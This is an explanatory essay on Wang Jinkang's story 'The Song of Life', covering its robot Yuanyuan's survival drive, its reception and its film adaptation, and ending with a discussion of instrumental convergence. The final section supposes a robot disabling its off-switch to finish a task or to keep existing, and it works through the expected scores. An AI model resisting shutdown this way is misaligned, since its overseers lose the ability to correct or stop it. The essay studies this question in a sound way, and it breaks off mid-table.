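# Wang Jinkang's "The Song of Life": encoding the will to survive in a robot

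## What happens in "The Song of Life", and who wrote it?

"The Song of Life" (生命之歌, *Shengming zhi ge*) is a science fiction story by the Chinese writer and engineer Wang Jinkang, first published in 1995. Its central character is Yuanyuan, a robot raised by a scientist as his own son. The scientist and his son-in-law study the "survival drive" (生存欲望), the wish of living things to go on existing. When Yuanyuan develops this wish too, the scientist's daughter has to decide whether to kill him. The story won the top Galaxy Award, China's main science fiction prize, for 1995, and a short film followed in 2021. *Wang Jinkang 王晉康*, a reference page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, dates the story to 2003, but that cannot be its first publication, since a collection named after it came out in 1998.

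### The author

Wang, born in November 1948, comes from Henan province in central China. He did well at school in both the sciences and the humanities and hoped to become a theoretical physicist. According to Zhao Haihong's *Wang Jinkang* (2013), a survey of his career by a fellow science fiction writer, he finished secondary school in 1966, just as the Cultural Revolution began and normal university admissions stopped. In 1968 he went to a rural commune as one of the "educated youth" whom the state sent to work on the land, and he stayed three years. He then made wooden casting patterns at a steelworks' iron mine, and from 1974 worked in a diesel engine factory in Nanyang. After the entrance examinations returned, he won a place at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1978, graduated in 1982 and joined a petroleum machinery plant. There he became a senior engineer and deputy head of the design institute,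 and pioneered the plant's work on heavy chassis for special vehicles. The SF Encyclopedia's *Wang Jinkang* has an iron foundry in place of the mine, but in the Locus interview *Spotlight on*, Wang lists his jobs as "farmer, miner, woodworker, and design engineer", which fits Zhao's account better.

Wang came to science fiction late and more or less by accident. As a student he read a good deal of modern literature and spent two years practising, writing a dozen or more realist short stories that he never published. In his forties, he told science fiction stories to his ten-year-old son, who liked the genre. One day the boy said that day's story was good, and Wang wrote it down and sent it to a magazine. The story, "Adam's Regression", appeared in May 1993, when Wang was 44. In 1994 *China Petroleum News*, an oil industry newspaper, ran an item about this under a headline about a ten-year-old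 who had unwittingly forced his father into becoming a science fiction star.

The magazine was *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), then the only one in China devoted to the genre. Xu Yanli (徐, 2022), in *科学 理性 哲学* ("Science, Reason, Philosophy"), calls it the country's most influential science fiction periodical and counts 49 of Wang's shorter works that it published. Under its original name, *Science Literature & Art*, it founded the Galaxy Award (银河奖, Yinhe Award) in 1986 with another magazine, *Tree of Wisdom*. *Tree of Wisdom* soon closed, and *Science Literature & Art* continued the award alone. In 1991 it became *Science Fiction World* and began giving the award annually. The award had grades in the mid-1990s. "Adam's Regression" won a first prize for 1993, and "The Song of Life" won the special prize, the grade above it.

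The magazine that had discovered Wang also ran the prize that made his name, at a time when China had little else in science fiction. The genre had flourished there in the early years of the People's Republic and again around 1980, then almost disappeared for a decade. Wang told Locus that it "nearly halted" in the late 1980s and that his generation began almost from scratch. Most readers were young. Zhao, who was one of them before becoming a contributor, recalls the near-magical pull of Wang's name in those years, and reports that Yao Haijun, an editor of *Science Fiction World*, called the 1990s the "Wang Jinkang era".

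Two stories came before "The Song of Life" in this run of prizes, and the first, "Adam's Regression", is closely related to it. An astronaut, Wang Yadang (Yadang is the Chinese form of Adam), returns from an interstellar voyage to an Earth where nearly everyone has a computer chip in the brain. The old brain scientist Qian Renjie, who invented these people, is also one of the last to refuse the operation. He hints that the astronaut could overthrow them only by accepting a chip himself and gaining their intelligence. The astronaut agrees. With his new mind he sees that the resistance was laughable, and that he and Qian were like the last two old monkeys to refuse fire. As a safeguard, one of Qian's rules requires the implant to switch off after ten years and leave its bearer an ordinary human for at least 100 days, after which the bearer decides whether to restart it.

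"Heaven's Fire", from 1994, is set in the Cultural Revolution and draws more directly on Wang's youth. Its hero, Lin Tiansheng, is a gifted but withdrawn boy whose family background counts against him. He reconsiders the old tale of the man who walks through walls, reasons that matter is largely empty space, and dies proving his theory. Zhao sees much of the young Wang in him. Wang has said that he usually starts with an idea and then works out the plot and characters. Both stories fit that method, as each centers on a scientific conjecture and the harm it brings, to one person in "Heaven's Fire" and to a whole family in "The Song of Life".

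### The plot

Zhao retells the final scene. Liu Weiping (柳, 2021) summarizes the whole plot in *惊奇·忧思·法自然* ("Wonder, Worry, Natural Laws"), an essay on Wang's view of science and technology. The account below relies on these two critics' summaries, which cover events and motives well but include little dialogue.

Kong Zhaoren (孔昭仁), a life scientist, wears himself out building Yuanyuan (元元), a robot that can grow up on its own. Yuanyuan, also called Xiao Yuanyuan ("little Yuanyuan"), develops in mind and body as a child does. He grows up in the family, and Kong's daughter thinks of him as her little brother. Both critics call her Kong Zheyun (孔哲云), but she is Kong Xianyun on *Double Helix*, Midnight Blur Films' page for the 2021 film.

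Kong is then terrified to discover that a robot with a survival drive has abilities far beyond those of people, and that if people let such robots develop, the robots will eventually replace them completely. He holds Yuanyuan's intelligence and physical development at the level of a five-year-old rather than destroy him.

It is not entirely clear how Kong knows. Liu's wording could mean either that Yuanyuan already had the drive and Kong saw what it did to him, or that Kong worked out the consequences in advance. Liu later writes that Yuanyuan "recovers" his mind, which favours the first reading, because he could hardly recover something he had never had. But Liu also describes Kong's research as unfinished when he gave it up, which fits the second better. The choice of reading somewhat affects how one judges Kong, who either cut short a mind that already wanted to live or kept a machine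 from ever reaching that point.

Kong's secret does not last, because his son-in-law, Pu Chongzhe (朴重哲), is also a scientist and takes up the work where Kong left it. Liu describes this as 一意孤行, a disapproving phrase for clinging to one's own course whatever others think. Pu deciphers what Liu calls the code of life, in which, on the story's premise, DNA carries the survival drive.

After that Yuanyuan gets his mind back. Neither critic explains whether Pu deliberately gives the robot his result or Yuanyuan finds it himself, and neither describes the song of the title or when it is heard. Both say that Yuanyuan begins to gather followers and means to "wake" (唤醒) the survival drive in every robot, a verb that suggests the drive is already in them but dormant. There are evidently many other robots in this world, and until now they have not cared whether they go on existing.

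Neither critic gives Yuanyuan's own reasons or quotes him on what he wants, and neither describes him hurting or threatening anyone. The case against him rests on Kong's forecast that people will lose their place once robots that want to live outstrip them. This makes the family's decision about whether to kill him much harder than it would be with a murderous machine, because as far as the summaries show, he has only woken up and looked for company.

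### The ending

In Zhao's account of the last scene, Kong Zhaoren has dropped his gun. Presumably he had meant to shoot Yuanyuan and could not, though Zhao does not say so explicitly. His daughter picks up the gun and, in "heart-rending pain", prepares to kill Yuanyuan, her "dear little brother". Zhao quotes both phrases from the story.

Both critics, Liu and Zhao, end their retellings there. They use the same verb, 准备, "prepares to", and neither writes that she fires or that Yuanyuan dies. The story could end with the gun in her hand, or it could continue to a shot that they chose not to reveal, so it is safest to say only that she resolves to kill him.

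According to Liu, she only wants to delay the day when robots come into their own by one or two hundred years, so that the old human civilisation has a little time to prepare. In Zhao's bleaker version, she gains whatever time she can even though nothing may save humanity from being left behind by history. She doesn't expect to win in either version, and the plot supports her view. Kong had already tried to hold the discovery back by keeping quiet and stunting his own creation, and one determined son-in-law undid that. If Pu could find the code, so could somebody else. Killing Yuanyuan would remove the first robot to spread the drive, and perhaps the only one for a long while, but it would not make the code any harder to find.

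Zhao reads the scene against "Adam's Regression". In both stories, a new kind of being arrives with advantages that people cannot match, and going along with it means the end of humanity as it was. The astronaut in the 1993 story goes along with it, while Kong Zheyun, in the story from two years later, does the opposite. The comparison is fair, and it also shows that the characters in the later story have fewer options. In "Adam's Regression", Qian Renjie's chips come with a rule that switches them off for a hundred days, and the people who carry them can choose to leave them off. Kong Zhaoren has no such arrangement with Yuanyuan, so once he fails to keep him a child, his only remaining option is to shoot him.

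The heroine, Kong Zheyun, chooses as a scientist as well as a sister. Wang has conceded that his characters tend to resemble each other, and Zhao names Kong Zheyun and her father among the examples of idealistic scientists who live by reason and whose inner lives are often desolate as a result. This similarity may be a weakness in the portraits, but the character type suits this plot. Kong Zheyun follows her father's argument and accepts it, and the last scene is painful because she still feels the same way about the boy.

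Readers in 1995 probably learned of these events in a different order from the one given here. Zhao credits the story's success partly to its twists and skilful suspense, and notes that Wang often borrowed techniques from detective fiction, on the principle that ideas in a popular genre succeed or fail with the story. A robot child who has stopped growing, in the house of a scientist who has abandoned his life's work, makes a good opening mystery. Kong's reason for stopping him would then be the solution, and the reader would learn it at about the time it was no longer of any use to the family.

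## How does the story encode the will to survive, and could that work?

In his 2011 essay *漫谈核心科幻* ("On Core Science Fiction"), Wang explains the premise of "The Song of Life", that DNA carries the survival drive. He writes that the drive belongs to consciousness but arises from complex combinations of matter. In his account, it lies in the "secondary sequence" (次级序列) of DNA and is essentially digital.

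The word "digital" fits DNA because each place in its long chain holds one of four chemical units, the bases adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). Each place therefore carries two bits of information, and a computer file can hold a whole gene without losing a letter. The meaning of "secondary sequence" is less clear. Biologists use "secondary structure" for the way stretches of a molecule fold, but "secondary sequence" is not a standard term in genetics, and Wang does not define it. He probably means a pattern that appears only above the level of single letters, as rhyme does in a poem.

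### Wang's standards for a good idea

Wang offers the premise as an example of what core science fiction (核心科幻) needs. Core science fiction is his term for the works that are easiest to tell apart from other genres. In them the grandeur of science is part of the beauty, so that nature is in effect a hidden author. They treat unreal events rationally, convey science that is broadly right, and use methods special to the genre, such as making humanity as a whole the protagonist. Wang thinks of science fiction as a fuzzy set, to which works belong by degree, and suggests that a degree above 0.8 makes a work typical of the core. Most of his own fiction falls within the core, but he does not rank it above other science fiction. He places *1984* and *Slaughterhouse-Five* outside it. He repeated the definition almost unchanged twelve years later in 科普时报 (2023), a popular science newspaper.

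Such fiction depends on a good central idea, and Wang has three tests for one. The idea should be original, striking and consistent with itself. It should also be essential to the plot. Wang's example is a story by He Hongwei in which a girl loves two men "at once", the way a computer shares its time between tasks. Another of He's stories fails this test because a reader could remove its mathematical idea without changing the plot. Ideally, the idea should also have a solid scientific core, meaning that present science cannot refute it, even if nobody can promise to confirm it.

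"The Song of Life" is original in giving the survival drive a material form. Zhao writes that no earlier Chinese science fiction had imagined one, and admires the idea's materialism, which leaves no room for the supernatural. The plot also depends on there being a code to decipher, because that is what Kong hides and Pu finds.

The story's scientific core is more doubtful. Wang admits that this test is demanding, because science fiction is literature. He names 地火 ("Underground Fire") and 十字 ("Cross"), his own novel about a weakened smallpox virus, as works that pass it. He leaves out "The Song of Life", although he had described its idea only a few paragraphs earlier. The two titles are only examples, so the omission doesn't show that he thinks the story fails.

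### The idea as an argument

Wang states his premise without arguing for it. To get from an animal's wish to live to a robot's, the story needs something like these steps:

1. Living things inherit the survival drive, so it has a physical carrier.
2. The carrier is DNA, so the drive is discrete information.
3. People can copy discrete information into any medium, including music.
4. A machine that receives the information acquires the drive.

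Music comes in through the title, which suggests that the code exists as a song.

The claim about inheritance is true of behaviour. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux points out that even bacteria approach useful things and move away from harmful ones. Nobody teaches them to, so they must inherit the ability from their parent cells.

It is unclear whether living things inherit a *wish* to survive. LeDoux separates "defensive survival circuits", which detect a threat and set off freezing or flight, from the feeling of fear, which he attributes to the thinking parts of the cortex. In experiments, people exposed to threats below the threshold of awareness reported no fear, even though their bodies and their amygdala, a brain region central to these defences, responded. Patients with a damaged amygdala could still have emotional experiences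 under some conditions. Other researchers disagree with LeDoux and think the older defensive circuits also produce the feeling. If LeDoux is right, Wang's premise confuses the avoidance of harm, which all life shares, with a conscious wish to live, which may need a brain similar to ours.

### From bases to notes

The strongest part of the argument is about copying. For example, the bases A, C and G could stand for the musical notes of the same names, and T, which has no matching note, could stand for E.

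| Base | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | A | C | G | E |

The sequence GATTACA then becomes the tune G A E E A C A. Anyone who knows the rule can turn each E back into a T and recover GATTACA, because each note stands for only one base. The tune carries 14 bits of information, the same as the DNA.

The geneticist Susumu Ohno did much the same with real genes nine years before Wang's story appeared. He was looking for repeated patterns in long printed sequences and decided that listening would be less tedious than reading, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gene Scientist Gets Tune Out of Life* (1988). He and Midori Ohno published the method and several scores. *The All Pervasive Principle of Repetitious Recurrence* (Ohno and Ohno, 1986) gives each base two neighbouring positions on the scale, in the rising order A, G, T, C, which fills an octave. Because the composer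 can choose between two notes for each base, GATTACA could become 2⁷, or 128, different melodies within a single octave, even before rhythm is varied, and all of them can be decoded back to GATTACA.

The Ohnos used this freedom to set a human gene to music. The gene codes for phosphoglycerate kinase, an enzyme that helps cells break down sugar. The gene's coding part is 1,257 bases long, which would take about 314 bytes on a computer. They tried various melodies for its most frequent patterns and kept the ones that seemed most fitting, which then determined the key and the metre. The result was a violin piece in D minor, which they found "hauntingly melancholy".

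Another of the Ohnos' experiments suggests that little of the mood came from the gene. They ran their rule backwards over a Chopin nocturne and got a sequence of bases with a recurring nine-letter phrase. Part of a mouse gene contains almost the same phrase, with one letter different, so they set that part for piano in the manner of the nocturne. Most listeners readily named Chopin as the composer, but much of the likeness came from the Ohnos' imitation of his style. Running the rule backwards also loses information, since two different notes turn into the same base and the rhythm disappears.

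The repeated phrases that Ohno was listening for may be the nearest real thing to Wang's "secondary sequence", because they form a pattern above the level of single letters. Variants of the ten-letter phrase AAGGCTGCTG recur in the enzyme gene, and the Ohnos took them for remnants of the short unit from which the gene first grew. But these variants appear indiscriminately in stretches that code for differently shaped parts of the protein. If they do not even correspond to the protein's shape, they are unlikely to encode anything the animal wants.

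Natural DNA sequences need a good deal of help to sound like music. A student team from Peking University worked on this for iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. The team's *DNA to Music* (2020) warns that their simpler code, which contains no music theory, would probably turn a natural gene into "a very unpleasing noise". The students therefore designed a second system, in which the bases select from options that already make musical sense. The first few bases set the key and the order of verses and choruses. Later ones select the rhythm of each phrase, then its chords, and finally the passing notes in between. The last bar of each section returns to the home chord whatever the DNA contains. *Rhapsody of Genetics*, a project of the University of Wisconsin's Kohler Fellows, also puts DNA through a composing system, with 36 instruments and 21 rhythms.

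The Peking team's rules make better music but lose some of the DNA sequence, so Yuanyuan would be better off with the noise if he needed the complete code. When the system chooses the key, A and T both give a major key and C and G both give a minor one, so a listener who hears a minor key can't tell whether the base was C or G.

### What a genome needs in order to act

Copying the sequence would not be enough, because a sequence of bases does nothing by itself. In a cell, molecular machines called ribosomes read working copies of the genes and build proteins, and some of those proteins influence which other genes the cell uses. The Peking students' chord system also needs rules to interpret the bases. The base A gives an F chord if the previous chord was C, a G chord if it was F, and a C chord if it was G, so someone who had only the letters could not tell what any of them meant. Because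 the chords depend on earlier ones, one early change can alter the style of the whole piece, which the team compares to a mutation in a gene that controls other genes.

The 1999 art installation *Genesis* illustrates the same point with living material. The artist Eduardo Kac and the geneticist Charles Strom took a sentence from the Bible that gives man dominion over every living thing and translated it into DNA bases. Strom then made the DNA, and bacteria carried it. The composer Peter Gena, who describes the work in *Selected Examples of DNA Music*, wrote software that played the sequence as music. The sentence thus existed as English, DNA and sound, as Wang's premise requires. But the bacteria gained no notion of dominion, because they have no way to read bases as English. A robot that stored or heard a genome would be in much the same position unless it also had a way to use it.

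A better precedent for the story might be the bacterial cell that Craig Venter's team produced in 2010 with a laboratory-made genome. In *从“设计生命”到理解生命* ("From 'Designing Life' to Understanding Life", 2017), the synthetic biologist Jin Fan recalls that Venter's side described it as the first self-replicating organism with a computer for a parent. Genetic information had passed through a machine and into a living thing. But the team had to put the new DNA into an existing bacterial cell, whose machinery could read it. Pu's discovery has to go the other way, from living things into a robot that has no cells.

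It is also unclear which part of the genome he would copy. LeDoux was at first inclined to think that animals had inherited their basic survival behaviours from ancient microbes through their genes, which is close to Wang's premise. He then found a simpler explanation. Every organism has to manage energy, regulate its fluids, defend itself and reproduce, but how it does so depends on its body. Some mammals run from danger, while others fly or swim. Flies freeze using their own circuits, without an amygdala.

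Pu is unlikely to have found a single genetic passage that means "stay alive". LeDoux notes that vertebrates, jellyfish and single-celled protozoa share certain genes, which would be a good place to start looking for a common text. In animals, however, those genes support learning by helping nerve cells change with experience, and LeDoux cautions that two species can share a gene without using it for the same purpose. The genes that let a bacterium escape from poison encode chemical sensors and the parts it swims with, and a robot would have no use for either.

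### A reply on the story's behalf

LeDoux's evidence is also the best defence of Wang. A fly and a rat can both freeze when in danger, though only the rat has an amygdala, so the drive to survive cannot be any one set of genes or nerve cells. It may be a pattern that different materials can carry, much as people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces or on a screen. Philosophers call this view of the mind functionalism. *The risks of unconcern* (2024), a paper on people with low sensitivity to threat, quotes LeDoux's description of an active survival circuit. Certain responses gain priority, other activities stop, attention turns to whatever is relevant to the threat, and the animal learns and remembers. A robot could do most of this with damage sensors, a program that puts escape ahead of its other tasks, and a memory of what went wrong last time.

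This preserves the idea that a machine could have a survival drive but weakens the idea that a scientist could find it written in DNA. An engineer would have to work out the pattern from the behaviour of whole animals and then rebuild it for the robot's body. The result would look nothing like a string of bases, and a robot with a different body would need a different version.

A single song might still be enough if the robots already had the pattern in them. Yuanyuan wants to "wake" the drive in other robots, and a short signal can do that if the machinery is already in place. A fire alarm carries almost no information, but it empties a building because the people inside already know how to leave. If the song is a similar trigger, Yuanyuan, whom Kong built to grow up as a child does, could plausibly respond to it. This reading fits the plot better than the idea that the song contains a complete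 blueprint, but it conflicts with Wang's 2011 statement that the drive itself lies in the sequence.

It would still be hard to know whether Yuanyuan wished to live or only behaved as if he did. LeDoux credits other adults with conscious experience because their brains have the same basic structure as ours and they can tell us what they feel. Yuanyuan could presumably tell his sister what he felt, but he does not have her kind of brain. Kong's fear does not depend on the answer, though, because robots that fought to survive could displace people whether or not they felt anything.

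## How was the story received in China?

"The Song of Life" won the Galaxy Award's special prize for 1995 and has kept its reputation since, though critics admire its idea more than its characters. The Galaxy Award is regarded as China's highest science fiction honour, according to 科普时报, and has had more than 200 winners.

Zhao lists a special or first prize for Wang in each of six years, for "Adam's Regression", "Heaven's Fire", "The Song of Life", "Sinai Nightmare" (1996), "Seven-Layered Shell" (1997) and "Leopard" (1998). In 1999 Wang asked the judges to leave him out of the competition to encourage newcomers, and then took a break. He returned in 2001 with 替天行道 ("Acting on Heaven's Behalf"), about a company whose seeds carry a gene for sterility, and won again. Xu puts his career total at 14 Galaxy Awards.

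"Leopard", like the ending of "The Song of Life", is about what people owe to a scientist's not-quite-human son. A scientist has given his son cheetah genes, and the young man breaks the Olympic 100-metre record but later kills the woman he loves in an animal frenzy. Her cousin strangles him and stands trial for murder. The defence wins by arguing that human law does not cover a being who is not human. In "The Song of Life", Kong's daughter has to decide the question herself, without a court.

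### The "Wang Jinkang era"

The prizes largely explain why Yao Haijun named the 1990s after Wang. *Science Fiction World* had no rival magazine, increased its circulation through the decade and used the award to build up a group of regular writers, so anyone who won every year was bound to dominate. Zhao says Wang's work took up "half the kingdom" of Chinese science fiction in those years, although she also names Xing He, Han Song and He Hongwei as excellent writers of the time.

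The era ended around the time Wang withdrew. Liu Cixin, who went on to write *The Three-Body Problem*, won nine Galaxy Awards between 1999 and 2012, according to *Notes on Authors* (2012), a guide to contributors in the translation journal *Renditions*. Zhao thinks Wang's later work was just as good but affected readers less, partly because it tended to be cerebral.

Yao gave "The Song of Life" much of the credit for Wang's position. In a 2002 essay that Zhao quotes, he praised the story's "dazzling" and pioneering central idea and wrote that it had "changed the face of Chinese science fiction". His praise should be discounted somewhat, because he worked for *Science Fiction World* and the essay appeared in the issue with its special feature on Wang. But Zhao, writing a decade later, reports general agreement that the story was Wang's best short work of the period. *Notes on Authors* lists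 it among his best-known works and says he often portrays more advanced life forms replacing humans.

Zhao's narrow claim, that the story was the first in China to give the survival drive a material form, is plausible given the history of Chinese robot fiction. Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, an account of a 2020 seminar, reports the scholar Wu Yan's outline of that history. In his view, early Chinese stories mostly showed robots as educational and obedient servants. Some writers went further between 1978 and 1983. Xiao Jianheng explored machine learning, and Wei Yahua considered what intelligent machines would mean for morality. Wang's new step was to give a robot a wish to live that a scientist could decipher, though others had complicated the obedient robot before him.

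Wu told the seminar that the stories of 1984 to 2000 deserve more thorough study. "The Song of Life" is from that period, but the seminar report does not mention it. Wu and the other main speaker, Feng Zhang, who writes as Sanfeng, contributed chapters to *Imagining AI*, a 2023 collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. Wu's chapter covers ancient China to the era of Deng Xiaoping, and Zhang's covers recent fiction.

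At the seminar, Zhang described a shift in fiction from AI built on logical rules to AI that learns through something like a network of neurons. He said that AI characters become more credible when they draw on real theories of algorithms. Wang's robot, Yuanyuan, belongs partly to each kind. He learns by growing up in a family, which resembles the newer kind, but his wish to live comes from a code that somebody has to crack.

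### What critics made of the daughter's choice

Zhao compares two opposite endings and admires the one in "Adam's Regression" because it avoids the cliché in which humanity always wins. The story also refers to a Chinese precedent for the astronaut's surrender, the Han dynasty general Li Ling, who had no choice but to go over to a foreign people.

Xu's distinction between science and reason could help explain why Wang ended the two stories so differently, though she does not compare them herself. She defines science as describing the world without a practical aim, whether people like it or not, and reason as using knowledge to serve human interests as far as possible. The astronaut in "Adam's Regression" accepts a change he cannot stop, which Xu calls a scientific attitude. Kong and his daughter act for the human side, which she counts as a victory of reason, not of science.

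This fits the two endings well, but Xu's broader scheme is less well supported. She argues that Wang's short stories are about science and his novellas about reason, and she treats "The Song of Life" as a novella, whereas Zhao calls it a short story. In describing the daughter, Zhao stresses her pain, while Xu says she weighs the matter repeatedly before siding "decisively" with humanity.

Xu's retelling adds that Kong fires at Yuanyuan and that his daughter, holding a pistol, then walks towards the boy. Xu and the film both call the daughter Kong Xianyun, so Zhao and Liu Weiping probably have her name wrong. Xu also describes Yuanyuan as a "biological robot" (生物机器人). If that means he contains living tissue, he may have cells that can read DNA after all, which would remove one of the main obstacles to giving him a drive written in genes.

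Xu quotes a speech about death to show how far reason goes in the story. According to the speech, life is an orderly arrangement of particles that temporarily holds back the growing disorder of the universe, so there is no reason to rejoice at living or grieve at dying. Xu attributes the speech to Kong Xianyuan. This is presumably Yuanyuan's full name, since it follows the same pattern as Xianyun's, although the speech would suit his father better. If Yuanyuan is the speaker, the robot who intends to awaken the will to live in all other robots sees no reason for it himself.

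Liu is more interested in what the story warns against. He places it first among Wang's warnings about technology, ahead of stories about virtual worlds and genetic engineering. He writes that earlier Chinese science fiction was mostly hopeful, which he connects with its role in popularising science and with the country's struggle to feed itself at the time. Ye Yonglie, for example, imagined a future city with artificial rice as big as pearls. Wang and Liu Cixin began to worry about technology once the economy was growing fast.

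Liu also finds a remedy in Wang's work and sums it up in the Daoist phrase 道法自然, "the Way follows nature". He builds on an essay by Hao Shusheng in a 2016 collection of studies of Wang, edited by the critic Wang Weiying. Hao writes that evolution has produced stable natural structures, which people should try to keep in balance when they change the world. From this Liu derives two tests for a technology: whether it helps to preserve the variety of living things, and whether it keeps nature in balance. He wants these tests to take priority over human advantage. Failing that, he wants people at least to put humanity as a whole before any individual.

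Only the fallback clearly supports the daughter. By that reasoning, she should give up one boy for the sake of everybody, much as the heroine of Wang's novel *Cross* exposes orphans she loves to a weakened smallpox virus to make humanity safer. Zhao points out that this view of individual lives conflicts with mainstream values. Liu's higher standard makes the killing harder to defend, because it would destroy the first of a new kind of being to preserve humanity's position. Liu does not address this difficulty.

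The main complaint about the story is that its characters are too similar to one another and to Wang's other scientists, as Wang has admitted. Xu places the depth of Wang's thought at the forefront of Chinese science fiction but doubts that his characters or narrative technique are outstanding. Zhao regards Mei Yin, the heroine of *Cross*, as an upgraded version of Kong's daughter. Mei Yin is brilliant, beautiful, devoted to orphans and good at kung fu, and Zhao finds her too perfect to be quite real.

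### Translations and the film

"The Song of Life" seems to have no published English edition. In 2024 Wang told Locus that many of his shorter works, including "A Song for Life", have been translated into foreign languages. He listed English, German, Japanese, Italian and Korean, but did not say which of these this story had been translated into. He said that foreign publishers arrange most of the translations and that he knows little about them.

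Wang's other work available in English includes the novella "Seeds of Mercury", which came out in English in 2023 and received a Hugo nomination, and the novel *Pathological*. Grogan's *Chinese science fiction's diversity celebrated in stories of zombie apocalypse* reports that Xueting Christine Ni also included him in *Sinopticon*, her anthology of 13 translated stories.

For people who don't read Chinese, the easiest way to meet Yuanyuan is therefore the 2021 short film, which has English subtitles. It keeps Wang's title in Chinese but is called *Double Helix* in English, after the shape of DNA. It lasts 27 minutes according to Film Fest Gent's *Double Helix (Sheng Ming Zhi Ge)* and 26 according to Fantasia International Film Festival's *Double Helix (Sheng Ming Zhi Ge)* (2021). Qiu Sheng, its writer and director, earned a degree in biomedical engineering before studying film. According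 to Midnight Blur Films, the film won best live action short at Shanghai and the international short film prize at Ghent.

At the start of the film, Yun and her younger brother Yuan escape from home at night, hide in the luggage compartment of a bus and reach an abandoned school, where Yuan's memories return. Flashbacks reveal the past, with the sound of a piano and a fire. Asian Movie Pulse's *Fantasia Short Film Review* (2021) explains that Yuan set fire to the woman who was both his mother and his owner, and that a company now wants to hunt him down. A secret revealed later changes the meaning of the fire and shows why people consider him dangerous.

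The film's biggest change is to make the sister a machine like her brother, as both Asian Movie Pulse and FictionMachine's *Fantasia Review* (2021) report. She does her best to protect him. In Wang's story she is human and has to choose between him and her species, so the change removes the conflict of loyalties that Wang's ending depends on. The film also gives people a more immediate reason to fear Yuan than Kong's forecast, because it starts from something he has already done.

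Even so, Qiu's sympathies seem to lie with the robots. In a statement for the film's UK premiere, he wrote that he had set the usual conflict between humans and robots inside a Chinese family to make it more dramatic, and that "symbiotic resonance between robots" might one day be the future. Kong's daughter picks up the gun to delay a very similar future. The curators of the UK screening called the film an "anti-Frankenstein tale" in which people abuse the AI. FictionMachine's reviewer liked the film's restraint but thought it too short for its ideas, and found one of them "oddly silly".

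### Wang's later machines

Wang kept returning to machines that might replace people, with quite different outcomes. In "The Beekeeper" (1999), a promising scientist named Lin Da visits a beekeeper several times and then kills himself, leaving the message "Don't wake the bees". Zhao suggests that Lin is himself a bee who has woken up and realised that a computer network of far greater intelligence sits above humanity like a god. Liu uses the verb in Lin's message, 唤醒, for what Yuanyuan wants to do to other robots in the earlier "The Song of Life", where waking threatens everyone else rather than the one who wakes.

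The robot Malesai in 兀鹫与先知 ("The Vulture and the Prophet") is more like Yuanyuan. He behaves badly in private, yet his greed for life makes him the prophet of the robot race. In "Seeds of Mercury", by contrast, people help a new kind of life develop. A scientist leaves behind tiny metallic creatures, which Zhao calls nano-machine life, and asks her heir to release them on Mercury because real life cannot be caged. Kong caged Yuanyuan by keeping him at the age of five, but Kong had more to fear because Yuanyuan lived on the same planet as the people he might replace.

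In other stories, machines do people no deliberate harm. Liu describes 一生的故事 ("The Story of a Lifetime"), set partly 300 years from now, when AI has far outgrown human intelligence. The computers remain loyal and become humanity's nannies, but people end up as puppets, honoured like idiot emperors. In "Sunday Virus", people similarly become so lazy that they stop evolving.

Wang appeared to have finished writing by 2020. He had announced *The Cosmic Crystal Egg* (宇宙晶卵, 2019) as his last novel, and Xu regretted his retirement. Then in March 2026 his novel 行歌三叠 (roughly "A Walking Song in Three Refrains") took first place for novels in the fourth SF Planet competition (科幻星球大赛). Peng (2026), in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗* ("When AI Arranges Everything, Will People Be Happy?"), describes the novel's superintelligence, 大妈妈 or "Big Mother", which gives people a perfect world where they live in comfort but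 gradually lose their drive and sense of purpose. The premise is so close to that of "The Story of a Lifetime" that the novel may be an expansion of it, as Wang often turns shorter works into longer ones.

Its hero, Ge Liang, travels 300 years into the past, where a fault in the time machine leaves him a "quantum ghost" who can see the world but cannot touch it. Big Mother offers to take him back and rebuild him. He refuses because he would lose his memories of loving his wife. Later he forces himself back into solid form to save their son from a car accident. Peng treats this as a defence of free will against technology. Big Mother is a very different danger from Yuanyuan. Her care leaves people with nothing to do, and Peng does not mention her wanting to go on existing.

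## Does a machine need to be given a will to survive?

The robots in "The Song of Life" do not care whether they exist until they acquire the survival drive from living things. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, defend a modern version of the view that machines do not want to survive unless they are given that drive. They argue that intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and does not supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured the ones that did. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they would serve whatever goals people gave them and would have no reason to fight for their lives as HAL does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

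The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since extended the argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and favour the friendly and obedient ones. He is answering Dan Hendrycks, who thinks the race between AI developers already exposes their systems to natural selection. If Hendrycks is right, a survival drive could evolve in machines without anyone writing one.

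Boudry also mentions some animals that do not put survival first. Human Progress' version of his essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, cites the honeybee, which dies when it stings, and the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating. Even in evolution, then, staying alive matters because it usually helps an animal pass on its genes. The main argument against Zador and LeCun makes a similar point about machines.

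### Survival as a means to something else

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a machine could protect itself without any survival drive. Their argument depends on the difference between a terminal goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues only because it helps with another goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot that wants to play chess well. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. Bostrom's more general instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue a few instrumental goals, including self-preservation, because these help with so many terminal goals.

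Neither the critics discussed above nor Omohundro and Bostrom compare Wang's story with this argument. The comparison is still useful, because a simple calculation shows how Yuanyuan differs from the chess robot.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 points to a robot. There is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch takes effort that lowers its score by 1 point. Its expected score is 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables the switch. It therefore disables the switch, even though it places no value on its own existence. Once it has finished the task, it has no reason to touch the switch.

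If the robot also has survival as a terminal goal, continuing to run is worth 5 points in itself. After the task, with the same 30% risk, it still prefers to disable the switch, which scores 4 points, over leaving it alone, which scores 3.5. Yuanyuan is in this position because the story's premise is that he wants to live for the sake of living.

| What the robot still has to gain | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
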